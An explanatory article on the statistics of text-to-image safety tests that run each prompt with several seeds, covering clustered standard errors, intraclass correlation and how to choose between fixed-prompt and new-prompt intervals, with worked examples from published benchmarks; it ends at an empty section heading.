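# Clustering by prompt in image safety tests that repeat each prompt over several seeds

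## What a safety test with repeated seeds measures

A text-to-image model produces a picture from a written description, called the prompt. Safety tests of these models measure how often the pictures contain violence, nudity, hate symbols or other material that a provider would want to keep out. The tester picks a list of prompts, generates one or more images for each, runs every image through an automatic classifier, and reports the share that the classifier marks unsafe.

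Many tests generate several images per prompt because the same prompt can produce a harmless image on one try and an unsafe one on another. The extra images usually provide less information than the same number of images from new prompts, since images from one prompt tend to be judged the same way. An error margin calculated as if every image were an independent trial can therefore be badly wrong.

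### From prompt and seed to verdict

A diffusion model such as Stable Diffusion starts from an array of random numbers and removes noise from it in steps. At each step, a neural network estimates the noise in the array, and the program subtracts a little of it. The process takes many steps because removing all the noise at once is extremely hard, according to *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2023). To push the picture towards the prompt, the network estimates the noise once with the prompt and once without it, and the program exaggerates the difference. In Stable Diffusion, the array is a compressed version of an image, and a decoder turns it into pixels at the end.

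Flow models work similarly. Their network predicts a direction from noise towards an image, and the program follows it in small steps. In a rectified flow, training favours nearly straight paths.

Both kinds of model start from random noise. The seed is a whole number that sets the random number generator used to produce that noise. The pseudo-code in the supplement to *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2023) has one line that samples the starting array from the seed. Some samplers draw more noise during generation, and those draws also depend on the seed. A new seed with the same prompt gives a different picture, in which the composition and pose may change and a person who was naked may be clothed.

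The same prompt and seed should give the same image only if the rest of the set-up stays the same. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) reports that batch size, numerical precision and the type of GPU also affect the output, and warns that a change in the serving software can alter the images in a safety evaluation even when the model has not changed.

The safety classifier is a second model, which takes an image and returns a label. Qu, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unsafe Diffusion*, built theirs from 800 generated images that three of the researchers labelled by hand. They trained five small classifiers, one each for sexual, violent, disturbing, hateful and political content, on top of CLIP, a model that relates images to text. An image counts as unsafe if it falls into any of the five categories. The classifier was correct on 90% of the labelled images held back from training. It flagged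 78% of the unsafe images, and 87% of the images it flagged were unsafe.

Classifiers also differ in what they flag. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) scored one model's output with four classifiers and got unsafe rates from 9.2% to 19.3%. Generating more images does not reduce such gaps, so an unsafe rate always depends on the classifier. The statistics below take the classifier's labels as given.

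### The prompt-by-seed table

The results of a test with repeated seeds fill a table with one row for each of the P prompts and one column for each of the K seeds. Each cell holds a 1 if the classifier marked that image unsafe and a 0 if it did not. An invented test with four prompts and four seeds might look like this:

| | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Seed 4 | Row average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
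| Prompt A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Prompt B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Prompt C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Prompt D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each prompt has an unsafe probability p_i, the chance that prompt i gives an unsafe image with a fresh seed. *SPOT* (2026) uses a more general version of this idea, treating a prompt as a distribution of images over noise seeds. The row average estimates p_i, but only roughly when there are few seeds. A prompt with p_i = 0.05 will still produce sixteen safe images from sixteen seeds 44% of the time, so a row of zeros does not show that the prompt is safe.

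The unsafe rate, μ, is the average of p_i over prompts. Friedrich and colleagues define it as the probability that the classifier flags an image the model generates from a prompt drawn from some distribution. The estimate of μ is the average of all P × K cells, which is 4/16, or 25%, in the invented table.

Another summary of the same table is the any-hit rate, the share of prompts with at least one unsafe image. *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports both this rate and the average over all images. In the invented table, the any-hit rate is 50%, twice the unsafe rate. It rises as K grows. A prompt with p_i = 0.3 has a 51% chance of at least one unsafe image in two tries and a 97% chance in ten, so any-hit rates from tests with different K are not comparable.

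### How published tests allot their images

Tests vary widely in how many prompts they use and how many images they generate per prompt. Qu and colleagues used 1,434 prompts: 500 from the message board 4chan, 404 from Lexica (a website that collects Stable Diffusion images and their prompts), 30 that they wrote from a template, and 500 harmless captions. They generated three images per prompt from each of four models, 17,208 in all. Stable Diffusion's highest rate of unsafe images, 68.89%, came from the template prompts. That rate is based on 90 images but only 30 prompts, all variations of one sentence.

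The I2P set (Inappropriate Image Prompts), also from 2023, is an older benchmark that later work often reuses. Schramowski and colleagues collected its 4,703 prompts from Lexica and generated ten images for each in their own evaluation. Their opening figure shows three prompts for which Stable Diffusion gave inappropriate images 20%, 60% and 80% of the time. These percentages are estimates of p_i. The data they published also include a fixed seed. In the *i2p adversarial split*, a subset of I2P prompts with inappropriate-image percentages of 50 or more, every row lists a single seed next to the prompt. A tester who regenerates the images from those seeds gets a table with one column and cannot tell a prompt that always fails from one that failed once. *InGuard* (2026) still uses a single seed, 42, for all its images.

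Tests that repeat prompts still commonly generate ten images per prompt. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) runs 1,184 prompts ten times each on every model and scores each prompt by the share of its ten images that the classifier flags. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, generate two images per prompt and report an any-hit rate, which they call the "risk ratio". Their text gives 6,432 prompts, but their table comparing datasets lists 6,341.

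The main test of Friedrich and colleagues instead uses 10,000 prompts with one image each. They then ran 256 of the prompts with 16 seeds each, on a model whose training data contained no image that their main classifier marks unsafe. That model still produced unsafe images, and they wanted to know whether a fixed group of prompts produced them. Of the 4,096 images, 15.58% were unsafe. Of the prompts, 57% never gave an unsafe image, 40% did for some seeds, and 2% did for every seed.

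| Test | Prompts (P) | Images per prompt (K) | Images per model | Summary reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qu and colleagues | 1,434 | 3 | 4,302 | Share of images |
| Schramowski and colleagues | 4,703 | 10 | 47,030 | Share of images |
| *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* | 1,184 | 10 | 11,840 | Share of images, per prompt |
| Zhang and colleagues | 6,432 | 2 | 12,864 | Share of prompts with any hit |
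| Friedrich and colleagues, main test | 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | Share of images |
| Friedrich and colleagues, repeated seeds | 256 | 16 | 4,096 | Share of images |

### Standard error, interval and coverage

Repeating a test with new prompts from the same source and new seeds will give a slightly different rate. The standard error is the typical size of this variation, defined as the standard deviation of the estimated rate over many imagined repetitions. A 95% interval is a range around the estimate, usually the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, from a method meant to include the true rate in 95 out of 100 repetitions. Coverage is how often the method's intervals actually include the true rate. If a method meant to have 95% coverage has only 70%, its intervals are too narrow and make people who use them too confident in the estimate.

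The usual formula for the standard error of a share is the binomial one:

standard error = √( μ(1 − μ) / (PK) )

A single verdict is 0 or 1 with average μ, so its variance is μ(1 − μ). If the verdicts are independent, their variances add, so the average over P prompts with K seeds each has variance μ(1 − μ)/(PK). The standard error is the square root of this variance. In practice, the tester uses the estimated rate in place of μ.

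For the test with 256 prompts and 16 seeds, the formula gives a standard error of √(0.1558 × 0.8442 / 4,096), or about 0.57 percentage points, and a 95% interval of ±1.11 points. Friedrich and colleagues report exactly this interval. They also ran the same prompts and seeds under two altered versions of the model, and the formula reproduces the intervals they report for both.

The step that adds the variances relies on the verdicts being independent, meaning that knowing one does not help predict another. If two verdicts agree more often than independent verdicts would, the variance of their average also includes a positive term for that agreement, which the binomial formula omits.

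### Two tests that both find 50%

Two hypothetical tests each have 100 prompts, 10 seeds per prompt and an unsafe rate of 50%. In the first, half the prompts fail with every seed and the other half never fail. In the second, every prompt fails with half its seeds. The binomial formula uses only the number of images, 1,000, and the unsafe rate, so it gives both tests a standard error of 1.6 points and an interval from 46.9% to 53.1%.

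We now draw 100 new prompts for each test from the same sources. In the first test, all ten images from a prompt have the same outcome, so the measured failure rate is the share of always-failing prompts among the 100. This share varies like the share of heads in 100 coin tosses, with a standard error of 5 percentage points, so a second run could easily come out at 43% or 58%. The nominal 95% binomial interval contains the true 50% only when the new sample has between 47 and 53 always-failing prompts. The probability of this, which is the interval's actual coverage, is about 52%.

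In the second test, p_i is the same for every prompt, so the 1,000 images are 1,000 independent trials and the binomial formula is correct. Repeating prompts makes the formula wrong only when p_i differs between prompts, because one image's verdict then helps predict the verdicts on other images from the same prompt. The design effect, the true variance divided by the binomial variance, is 10 in the first test and 1 in the second.

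All this assumes that each repetition of the test draws new prompts. If the tester keeps the same 100 prompts and changes only the seeds, the first test returns exactly 50% every time, and the binomial interval is too wide instead of too narrow. Which kind of repetition matters depends on whether the tester wants the rate to describe only those 100 prompts or the larger set they were drawn from.

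Clustering by prompt is mostly not a problem when a test generates only one image per prompt, as long as the prompts are independent draws. Friedrich and colleagues give a binomial standard error of about 0.4 points for their 10,000-prompt test, and repeated seeds don't affect that figure because the test uses one image per prompt.

The percentages published for the 256-prompt test, 57%, 40% and 2%, fit only one split: 147 prompts were never unsafe, 103 were unsafe for some seeds, and 6 were unsafe for all sixteen. If the 4,096 verdicts had been independent, each with a 15.58% chance of being unsafe, about 17 prompts would have produced no unsafe images, and a prompt that failed every time would have been next to impossible. The actual results fall between independence and full agreement within each prompt, since 153 prompts got the same verdict for all sixteen seeds and 103 got a mix.

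## Deciding which prompts and seeds the result should speak for

A tester who repeats the test can keep the prompts and draw new seeds, draw new prompts and seeds, or keep both. The same table of verdicts gives an interval of a different width in each case.

### Three kinds of repetition

Suppose a company runs the same 500 prompts after every update to its image generator. It wants to know whether a change in the unsafe rate on those prompts came from the update or just from different seeds. Because the prompts stay the same between runs, the company needs a fixed-prompt interval, which covers only the variation from seeds.

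A claim about a model's general safety needs a new-prompt interval, which covers variation from the choice of prompts as well as from seeds. When a provider tells a regulator that 5% of images for a certain kind of request are unsafe, the claim also covers requests that are not on the test list. Another list of the same kind might have contained more of the prompts that often fail.

If both prompts and seeds stay the same, nothing is random. A company that has generated 4,000 pictures for a stock catalogue can count how many the classifier flags. The count has no sampling error, although the classifier may be wrong about individual pictures.

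Researchers also fix both the prompts and the seeds to compare methods. *TIDIER* (2026), which presents a method for detecting and repairing hateful content in generated images, compares methods on the same pairs of prompt and seed, so that the starting noise cannot cause the differences. The result is exact for those pairs, but other seeds could give a different gap between the methods. The same is true of *InGuard*, which uses a single seed, so all its prompts also share any peculiarities of that seed.

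### Deriving the two variances

The law of total variance splits the variance of a quantity into two parts: the variance of its group averages and the average variance within the groups. Here the quantity is the verdict on one image and the groups are the prompts. For prompt i the verdict is 1 with probability p_i, so its average is p_i and its variance is p_i(1 − p_i). The split is therefore

μ(1 − μ) = variance of p_i + average of p_i(1 − p_i)

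The first term on the right is the between-prompt variance and the second is the within-prompt variance. The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the between-prompt variance divided by the total. It is 0 when all prompts have the same unsafe probability, and 1 when every prompt either always fails or never does. The between-prompt variance is therefore ρμ(1 − μ), and the within-prompt variance is (1 − ρ)μ(1 − μ).

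If the prompts are fixed, the p_i do not change from one repetition to the next. The row average for prompt i, taken over K independent seeds, has variance p_i(1 − p_i)/K. Averaging P such rows divides the average of these variances by P:

variance with fixed prompts = μ(1 − μ)(1 − ρ)/(PK)

In this formula, μ and ρ describe the list itself.

If each repetition draws new prompts, a row average also varies because p_i does. More seeds do not reduce that part, since all K images in the row have the same p_i. The row average has variance ρμ(1 − μ) + (1 − ρ)μ(1 − μ)/K, and averaging over P independently drawn prompts gives

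variance with new prompts = μ(1 − μ)[ρ/P + (1 − ρ)/(PK)]

The binomial variance is μ(1 − μ)/(PK). The fixed-prompt variance is (1 − ρ) times the binomial variance, so the binomial interval is too wide for a fixed list whenever ρ is above 0. The new-prompt variance is (1 + (K − 1)ρ) times the binomial variance, so the binomial interval is too narrow for new prompts whenever ρ is above 0 and K is above 1. In the earlier example where half the prompts always fail, ρ is 1, and the formulas give the same standard errors as before, zero for the fixed list and 5 points for new prompts.

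The binomial formula would fit if the tester picked a prompt at random from the list for each image, because the verdicts would then be independent draws with average μ. Some prompts would come up more often than others by chance, which adds variation that a test with exactly K images per prompt avoids.

| What the repetition uses | Example of a decision | Variance of the estimated rate |
|---|---|---|
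| Same prompts, fresh seeds | Did an update change the rate on our test suite? | μ(1 − μ)(1 − ρ)/(PK) |
| New prompts, fresh seeds | How often does the model fail on requests of this kind? | μ(1 − μ)[ρ/P + (1 − ρ)/(PK)] |
| Same prompts, same seeds | How many pictures in this catalogue does the classifier flag? | 0 |

For the test with 256 prompts and 16 seeds, Friedrich and colleagues report the binomial margin, ±1.11 points. They do not report ρ, which a tester would estimate from the verdicts. If ρ were 0.5, the margin would be ±0.79 points for the same prompts with new seeds and ±3.24 points for new prompts, so the published margin would be wrong in both cases.

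### The same split in language-model tests

People who test language models face the same choice when they ask a model each question several times. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) treats a test's questions as a random sample from a "hypothetical, infinite, unseen" population. The aim is then to estimate the model's average score in that population, and the particular questions matter only as evidence about that average.

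Miller splits the variance the same way, into the variance of the average score per question (between prompts) and the average variance of repeated answers to one question (within prompts). In his worked example, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, so the two parts are 1/12 and 1/6, and ρ is 1/3. With ten answers per question, the true variance of the mean score is four times the binomial variance for new questions and two thirds of the binomial variance for the same questions. Miller warns against computing a standard error from the pooled answers, because several answers to one question are not independent draws from the population.

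*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) divides total noise into prediction noise and data noise. Prediction noise comes from generating different answers to the same question, and data noise comes from sampling one set of questions rather than another, equally good set. The variance of the total noise is the sum of their variances. In an image test, prediction noise is the variation from seeds and data noise is the variation from the choice of prompts.

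Wang accepts measuring prediction noise alone when the tester cares only about a specific set of questions, as in a driving test whose questions are public. He argues that most tests are meant to measure an underlying ability, so they must also count data noise. He also criticises researchers who run a test several times and report only the spread of the scores. An image tester who runs one prompt list with five seeds and reports only the standard deviation of the five rates leaves out data noise in the same way.

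NIST, the US standards agency, makes a similar distinction in *New Report* (2026), which announces a longer publication on the statistics of AI tests. Benchmark accuracy is the score on the questions in the test, and generalized accuracy is the score across the wider set of similar questions. One common method estimates the standard error by dividing the standard deviation of the question scores by the square root of the number of questions. NIST finds that the resulting confidence intervals are valid for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy. Two models can therefore differ significantly on the benchmark even when the evidence is too weak to show a difference across similar questions.

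### When to count prompts as a sample

Psychologists have argued about this question too. In a typical language experiment, many participants respond to the same few words. Researchers treated the participants as a sample of people but the words as if they were the only words of interest, yet drew conclusions about language in general. In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark called this the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy".

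The mistake can produce many false findings. Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated experiments and found that in extreme cases two standard tests could produce false positives at least ten times as often as intended. Each test allows for variation between people or between words, but not both. According to *The generalizability crisis*, psychologists routinely model the variation between people, but few do the same for stimuli or tasks, even when they clearly mean to generalize over them. A binomial interval attached to a claim about a model's general safety similarly leaves out the variation between prompts.

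A tester need not always use the wider interval. *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* (Abadie, Athey and colleagues, 2017) argues that the decision depends on how the data were produced. For sampling, the paper's test is whether the population of interest contains clusters that are missing from the sample. In an image test with fixed K, a company that cares only about its 500 prompts has no missing clusters, but a provider making a claim about prompts in general has many.

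Abadie and colleagues used a simulation to show that the data alone cannot settle whether to cluster standard errors. They simulated a population of ten million units in 100 clusters and drew about 1% of the units at random, which gave a sample containing all 100 clusters. The clustered standard error for the estimated treatment effect was 0.100, and the ordinary one was 0.004. Someone who chose by comparing the two would have picked the clustered one. Over 10,000 repeated samples, however, the ordinary confidence intervals had accurate coverage and the clustered ones were much too wide.

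Some cases fall in between because the population is a finite list of prompts. Friedrich and colleagues scored some of their models on a random 4,000 of their 10,000 prompts. On one model, the smaller set gave 15.62% and the full set 16.66%, a difference they considered within sampling error. When a tester draws P prompts at random from a list of N and wants the rate for that list, the ρ/P term is multiplied by about 1 − P/N. For 4,000 prompts out of 10,000, it falls by 40%. For 256 out of 10,000, it would fall by less than 3%, so the new-prompt formula would be close enough.

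### Safety prompts are rarely a random sample

Testers who draw prompts at random from a list can make claims about the whole list. Most want to make claims about prompts beyond the list, but the usual justification is weak because it assumes that the prompts are a random sample of some wider set. *How to Run Linear Mixed Effects Analysis for Pairwise Comparisons?*, a tutorial for psychologists, describes the stimuli in an experiment as "only a random sample" of those that the researchers could have shown. Safety prompts are usually not a random sample, because testers search prompt collections for keywords, ask people to attack the model, or fill a quota for each type of harm.

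*Adversarial Nibbler* (2024) collected prompts through open red-teaming, in which volunteers try to make a model fail. A standard text toxicity classifier marked only 0.26% of the prompts as unsafe, although human raters judged many of the rest unsafe. The prompts in such a collection depend on who took part and which tricks they tried. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* pools prompts from four earlier studies, all chosen to elicit unsafe content, so its list reflects the choices made in each study.

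Some testers select prompts by the outcome they are measuring. *Image-Perfect Imperfections* (2024) took prompts from two collections of prompts and images, and kept only those whose existing image was labeled unsafe. In a simple model of this kind of selection, a tester generates one image per prompt and keeps the prompt only if the image is unsafe, so prompt i stays with probability p_i. The average unsafe probability among the kept prompts is then the average of p_i² divided by the average of p_i, which equals μ + ρ(1 − μ). If μ is 5% and ρ is 0.3, this average is 33.5%. An interval around 33.5% could have perfect coverage for prompts selected this way and still be useless for estimating the unsafe rate in the original collection.

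The general objection is old. Berk and Freedman (2001), in *Statistical Assumptions as Empirical Commitments*, discuss how social scientists generalize from a sample to a population. Koplenig (2019), in *Against statistical significance*, applies their argument to language data and quotes their statement that standard errors rest on random sampling as "a matter of mathematical necessity". According to Sterba (2009), some psychology textbooks say that nonrandom samples do not support statistical inference at all.

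The objection weakens the fixed-prompt interval much less. That interval requires independent seeds, which the tester can produce with a random number generator, and it requires no assumption about where the prompts came from. The new-prompt interval also treats the prompts as randomly chosen, but in most safety tests nobody chose them at random.

Critics of Clark defended the simpler analysis on related grounds. They argued, as Schuurman (2011) summarises, that researchers often match their words carefully instead of sampling them, and that good matching removes much of the bias when comparing two conditions. Running two image models on the same prompts similarly reduces bias in the comparison between them. It does not help when estimating a single unsafe rate, because the effect of a harsh prompt list cannot cancel out without a second condition.

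### How far the replies go

One reply is to define the population by the procedure that produced the prompts, so that the new-prompt interval covers the lists that the same keywords, recruits or quotas would have produced on another occasion. *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* relies on something like this. In strict mode, its evaluation of the I2P benchmark stops if any prompt or image is missing, but its bootstrap treats the complete list as a sample and is meant to show vulnerability "under random prompt sampling".

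Treating the prompts as a sample of those the collection procedure could find is reasonable if someone could repeat the procedure. A keyword search on a large website is roughly repeatable. A red-teaming event is harder to repeat, since the second group of attackers might have read about the first. Clustering by prompt also assumes that prompts are independent draws, which is false when one attacker submits twenty versions of a successful trick. Even if the draws are independent, the result applies only to prompts that this procedure finds, and their unsafe rate may be far from the rate in ordinary use.

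Weights can bring the result closer to ordinary use. The tester divides the prompts into groups, estimates the unsafe rate in each, and averages the rates using each group's share of real requests as its weight. The variance of the result is the sum of the variances of the group rates, each multiplied by the square of the group's weight. Friedrich and colleagues used 1,000 safe prompts and 9,000 adversarial ones, 1,000 for each of nine harm categories, and they say that this mix does not reflect typical use. For the model trained without images labelled unsafe, the unsafe rate was 1.2% on the safe prompts, 18.3% on the adversarial ones, and 16.6% overall. If 99% of real requests resembled the safe prompts and 1% resembled the adversarial ones, the weighted rate would be 1.4%.

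The margin on that 1.4% is about ±0.7 points, and nearly all of that margin comes from the 1,000 safe prompts, on which the classifier flagged only 12 images. Friedrich and colleagues consider a rate of about 1% to be at the level of the classifier's noise, so the weighted figure may mostly reflect false alarms. The 99% is made up for this example, and any tester without usage data would also have to make it up. Within each group, the prompts are still whatever the tester managed to collect.

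Harm categories need weights too. Friedrich and colleagues took a subsample of 4,000 prompts and looked at 609 that had produced an unsafe image. These included 154 nudity prompts and 19 animal-cruelty prompts, although the full list has equal numbers of both. A tester who doubled the number of nudity prompts would therefore raise the overall rate without any change in the model. If every repetition of the test keeps the same category quotas, differences between categories no longer add to the variance, and the new-prompt formula gives an interval that is somewhat too wide.

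The remaining reply is to report both intervals, as NIST does for language models. With the example value of ρ, the result of the 256-prompt test would be 15.58% unsafe, ±0.79 points for these prompts with fresh seeds and ±3.24 points for new prompts drawn in the same way. Reporting both requires no further testing. A reader who rejects the imagined population can use the narrower interval, but it applies only to these 256 prompts. The wider interval is not a safe upper limit either, because it leaves out any kind of prompt that the collection procedure would never have found.

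For a regression test on a fixed suite, the fixed-prompt interval is enough. For a claim about general safety, the new-prompt interval is the better default if the tester states how the prompts were chosen and which population the interval assumes. The 2012 edition of *Statistical Assumptions as Empirical Commitments* warns that statistical technique achieves little without a deep understanding of how the data arose. A tester who cannot describe a procedure for producing a second list of prompts has no basis for the wider new-prompt interval and should limit the claim to the prompts tested.

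## Measuring how much of the variation comes from the prompt

The widths of the fixed-prompt and new-prompt intervals both depend on ρ, the share of a single verdict's variance that comes from differences between prompts. The examples so far assumed a value for ρ. A tester who has run each prompt with at least two seeds can instead estimate it from the table of verdicts with a one-way analysis of variance.

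### From the table to ρ

The method compares how far apart the prompt averages are with how much the verdicts vary from seed to seed. For P prompts with K seeds each, the steps are:

1. Divide each prompt's unsafe count by K to get its prompt average, a_i. The average of all the a_i is the estimated unsafe rate, m.
2. Calculate the mean square between prompts, B. Square each difference a_i − m, add up the squares, multiply by K and divide by P − 1.
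3. Calculate the mean square within prompts, W. Add up a_i(1 − a_i) over all prompts, multiply by K and divide by P(K − 1).
4. Subtract W from B and divide by K. The result estimates the between-prompt variance.
5. Divide that estimate by the sum of itself and W. The result estimates ρ.

Steps 4 and 5 combine into one formula:

ρ = (B − W) / (B + (K − 1)W)

The divisors are P − 1 and K − 1 instead of P and K because the averages come from the same verdicts as the differences, which makes the differences slightly too small.

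*Intraclass correlation* (Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen, 2019) derives the formula from the average values the two mean squares would have over many repetitions of a study. W would average to the within-prompt variance, and B to that variance plus K times the between-prompt variance. Subtracting W from B therefore removes the seed noise, and dividing the result by K leaves the between-prompt variance.

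Their derivation assumes normally distributed measurements, but a verdict is either 0 or 1. The subtraction still works for verdicts because it only requires independent prompts and independent seeds. Medical researchers use the same formula for yes/no outcomes in patients grouped by clinic, as in *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in primary care patients with type 2 diabetes*. According to *Neighborhood clustering of non-communicable diseases*, earlier studies found that the formula performs well for such outcomes over a wide range of ρ and group sizes. The estimate is slightly too low on average, but *Review of sample size determination methods for the intraclass correlation coefficient* describes this bias as small when ρ is high.

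### An example with eight prompts

A hypothetical test has 8 prompts with 5 seeds each. The numbers of unsafe images per prompt are 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 3 and 5, so 9 of the 40 images (22.5%) are unsafe.

| Prompt | Unsafe images | a_i | (a_i − m)² | a_i(1 − a_i) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 0 each | 0 | 0.0506 each | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.0006 | 0.16 |
| 7 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.1406 | 0.24 |
| 8 | 5 | 1 | 0.6006 | 0 |
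| Sum | 9 | | 0.995 | 0.40 |

The mean square between prompts is 5 × 0.995 / 7, or 0.711. The mean square within prompts is 5 × 0.40 / 32, or 0.0625. The between-prompt variance is therefore (0.711 − 0.0625) / 5, or 0.130. This makes ρ equal to 0.130 / (0.130 + 0.0625), or about 0.67, so about two thirds of the variance of a single verdict comes from the prompt.

Counting pairs of images gives the same answer and makes it easier to see what ρ measures. Each prompt has 10 pairs of images, for a total of 80 pairs that share a prompt. In 10 of these (12.5%), one image is safe and the other unsafe. The same is true of 269 (38.4%) of the 700 pairs that combine images from different prompts. One minus the ratio of the first percentage to the second is 0.67. This calculation always matches the analysis of variance when every prompt has the same number of seeds. If sharing a prompt made no difference,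 the two percentages would be about equal and ρ would be about 0.

An estimate of ρ from eight prompts is very rough. Dropping prompt 8, which failed every time, would lower the estimate to 0.34, while dropping one of the prompts that never failed would leave it at about 0.67. *How should a cluster randomized trial be analyzed?*, a guide to medical trials that assign whole groups of patients to a treatment, warns that estimates of ρ are often very imprecise, especially with few groups. In an image test the groups are the prompts, so adding seeds to the same eight prompts would not make the estimate much more precise.

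### Why the raw variance of prompt averages is too large

The variance of the prompt averages is the prompt's part plus W/K, the seed noise left in an average of five verdicts. In the example, that variance is 0.995 / 7, or 0.142, and subtracting W/K leaves 0.130 as the prompt's part.

Failing to subtract the chance variance in prompt averages causes a larger error when prompts differ less. If every prompt has the same unsafe probability, the true ρ is 0, but the averages over K seeds still vary by chance, with a variance equal to 1/K of the total variance of a verdict. With five seeds per prompt, a tester who skipped the subtraction would attribute about 20% of the variance to prompts, and with two seeds, about 50%.

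Something similar happened in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025), which ran AI agents up to 64 times on each question and estimated the share of variance due to differences between questions. The formula uses the raw variance of the question averages. On the 53 easiest questions of GAIA, a test that requires reasoning and tool use, the estimate for GPT-4o with web search fell from 0.648 with two runs per question to 0.587 with eight and 0.561 with 64.

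They attribute the fall to early estimates settling down, and conclude that ρ needs 8 to 16 runs on structured tasks and at least 32 on complex ones. Most of the fall happens because their formula doesn't subtract the noise. If the 64-run estimate is about right, the formula should give 0.64 with two runs, close to the 0.648 they found. For GPT-5 on the 26 hardest questions, it should give 0.686 with two runs, which is exactly what they report. The match is worse for GPT-4o on those questions, where it should give 0.48 and they found 0.43. Subtracting the noise from the two-run figure of 0.648 gives 0.57, so two runs would have been almost enough to get the 64-run answer.

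The same noise affects any attempt to identify the worst prompts. *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* measures worst-case vulnerability by repeatedly drawing 25 prompts, with ten images each, and recording the highest unsafe percentage among them. If all 25 prompts had a true unsafe probability of 20%, the highest observed percentage would still average about 47%.

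### One seed per prompt, and estimates below zero

With one seed per prompt, every prompt average is 0 or 1 and the formula for W divides zero by zero. No two images in the table share a prompt, so it contains no information about ρ. In the main test of Friedrich and colleagues, which used 10,000 prompts with one image each, the model trained without unsafe images produced unsafe images 16.6% of the time. That rate would be about the same whether a sixth of the prompts always produced unsafe images or every prompt did so a sixth of the time. Two seeds per prompt are enough to tell these cases apart.

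The estimate of ρ can be negative. This happens when B is smaller than W, meaning the prompt averages are closer together than seed noise alone would normally make them. If each of the eight prompts had one unsafe image out of five, B would be 0 and the estimate would be −0.25, the lowest possible value with five seeds. With K seeds, the minimum is −1/(K − 1).

The true ρ is a share of variance and cannot be negative if the seeds are independent. Liljequist and colleagues call a negative value "simply a bad (unfortunate) estimate", which can occur by chance when there are few groups (here, prompts). A tester can report the value as calculated and use 0 in the variance formulas. Chance is a less convincing explanation for a clearly negative estimate from hundreds of prompts, so the tester should then check whether the images are independent.

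### The test with 256 prompts and 16 seeds

Friedrich and colleagues ran their repeated-seed test on a rectified flow model with 1.2 billion parameters. Their main classifier, LlavaGuard, marked 638 of the 4,096 images (15.58%) unsafe. Of the 256 prompts, 147 never produced an unsafe image, 103 produced one for some seeds, and 6 produced one for every seed. The researchers conclude that the remaining unsafe output comes from chance during generation rather than from a fixed set of prompts that always fail.

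The counts support this conclusion only in part. The six prompts that always failed produced 96 of the unsafe images, about 15%. The other 542 came from prompts that failed with only some seeds, so chance clearly matters. But all the unsafe images came from 109 prompts, and the other 147 produced none in 2,352 attempts, which would be very unlikely if prompts made no difference.

They do not report ρ, but their figures limit its possible range. The 103 mixed prompts produced 542 unsafe images, an average of 5.3 out of 16 per prompt. Each mixed prompt produced between 1 and 15 unsafe images, since prompts with 0 or 16 belong to the other groups. The estimate of ρ is lowest if all the mixed prompts were close to the average, and highest if as many as possible had 1 or 15 unsafe images.

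| | Mixed prompts least spread out | Mixed prompts most spread out |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe counts of the 103 mixed prompts | 76 with 5, 27 with 6 | 71 with 1, one with 6, 31 with 15 |
| Mean square between prompts | 0.691 | 1.723 |
| Mean square within prompts | 0.094 | 0.026 |
| ρ | 0.28 | 0.80 |

The analysis of variance on these 4,096 verdicts must therefore give a ρ between about 0.28 and 0.80. Neither extreme is likely, because real prompts probably have a range of unsafe probabilities. A beta-binomial model fitted to the published counts gives about 0.49, which would make the interval for new prompts roughly three times as wide as the published one. A different sample of 256 prompts would give a somewhat different estimate.

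Readers could have calculated ρ exactly if the paper had reported either the number of prompts with each count from 0 to 16 or the sum of the squared counts. The researchers license their generated images and annotations to other researchers, so anyone with access could do the calculation if the release includes this test.

### Two meanings of "most of the variance comes from the prompt"

For a single image, ρ is the share of the variance that comes from the prompt. In the 256-prompt test, this share could be anywhere from 28% to 80%, and is perhaps about half. The published figures are therefore not enough to determine whether the claim that the prompt matters more than the seed is true in this sense.

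For the estimated unsafe rate, the prompt's share is much larger. Each prompt average combines 16 seeds, which divides the seed noise by 16 but leaves the differences between prompts as they were. If the tester would draw new prompts in a repetition, the share of the rate's variance that comes from prompts is

ρ / (ρ + (1 − ρ)/K)

With 16 seeds per prompt and the limits on ρ above, this share is between 86% and 98%. So for any ρ between those limits, most of the uncertainty about the rate comes from having only 256 prompts.

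The two shares can differ even more when ρ is small:

| ρ | 1 seed | 2 seeds | 5 seeds | 16 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 10% | 18% | 36% | 64% |
| 0.28 | 28% | 44% | 66% | 86% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 67% | 83% | 94% |
| 0.80 | 80% | 89% | 95% | 98% |

With a ρ of 0.1, the seed accounts for 90% of the variance of a single verdict, but with 16 seeds per prompt, the prompts account for nearly two thirds of the variance of the rate. The choice of prompts therefore matters for a rate meant to apply to new prompts, though a researcher could easily miss this when looking at individual images, because the verdict changes with the seed. If the list of prompts is fixed, all the variance of the rate comes from seeds.

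Tests of language models show a similar gap. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) splits the variance by source in AILuminate, a safety benchmark in which a judge model rates answers in 12 hazard categories. Noise between repeated ratings is a large part of the variance for a single item but less than 0.5% of the variance of the average score, because the average includes so many ratings. The largest part of the average's variance comes from the choice of judge model, which plays the same role as the safety classifier in an image test.

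### Other evidence that verdicts change with the seed

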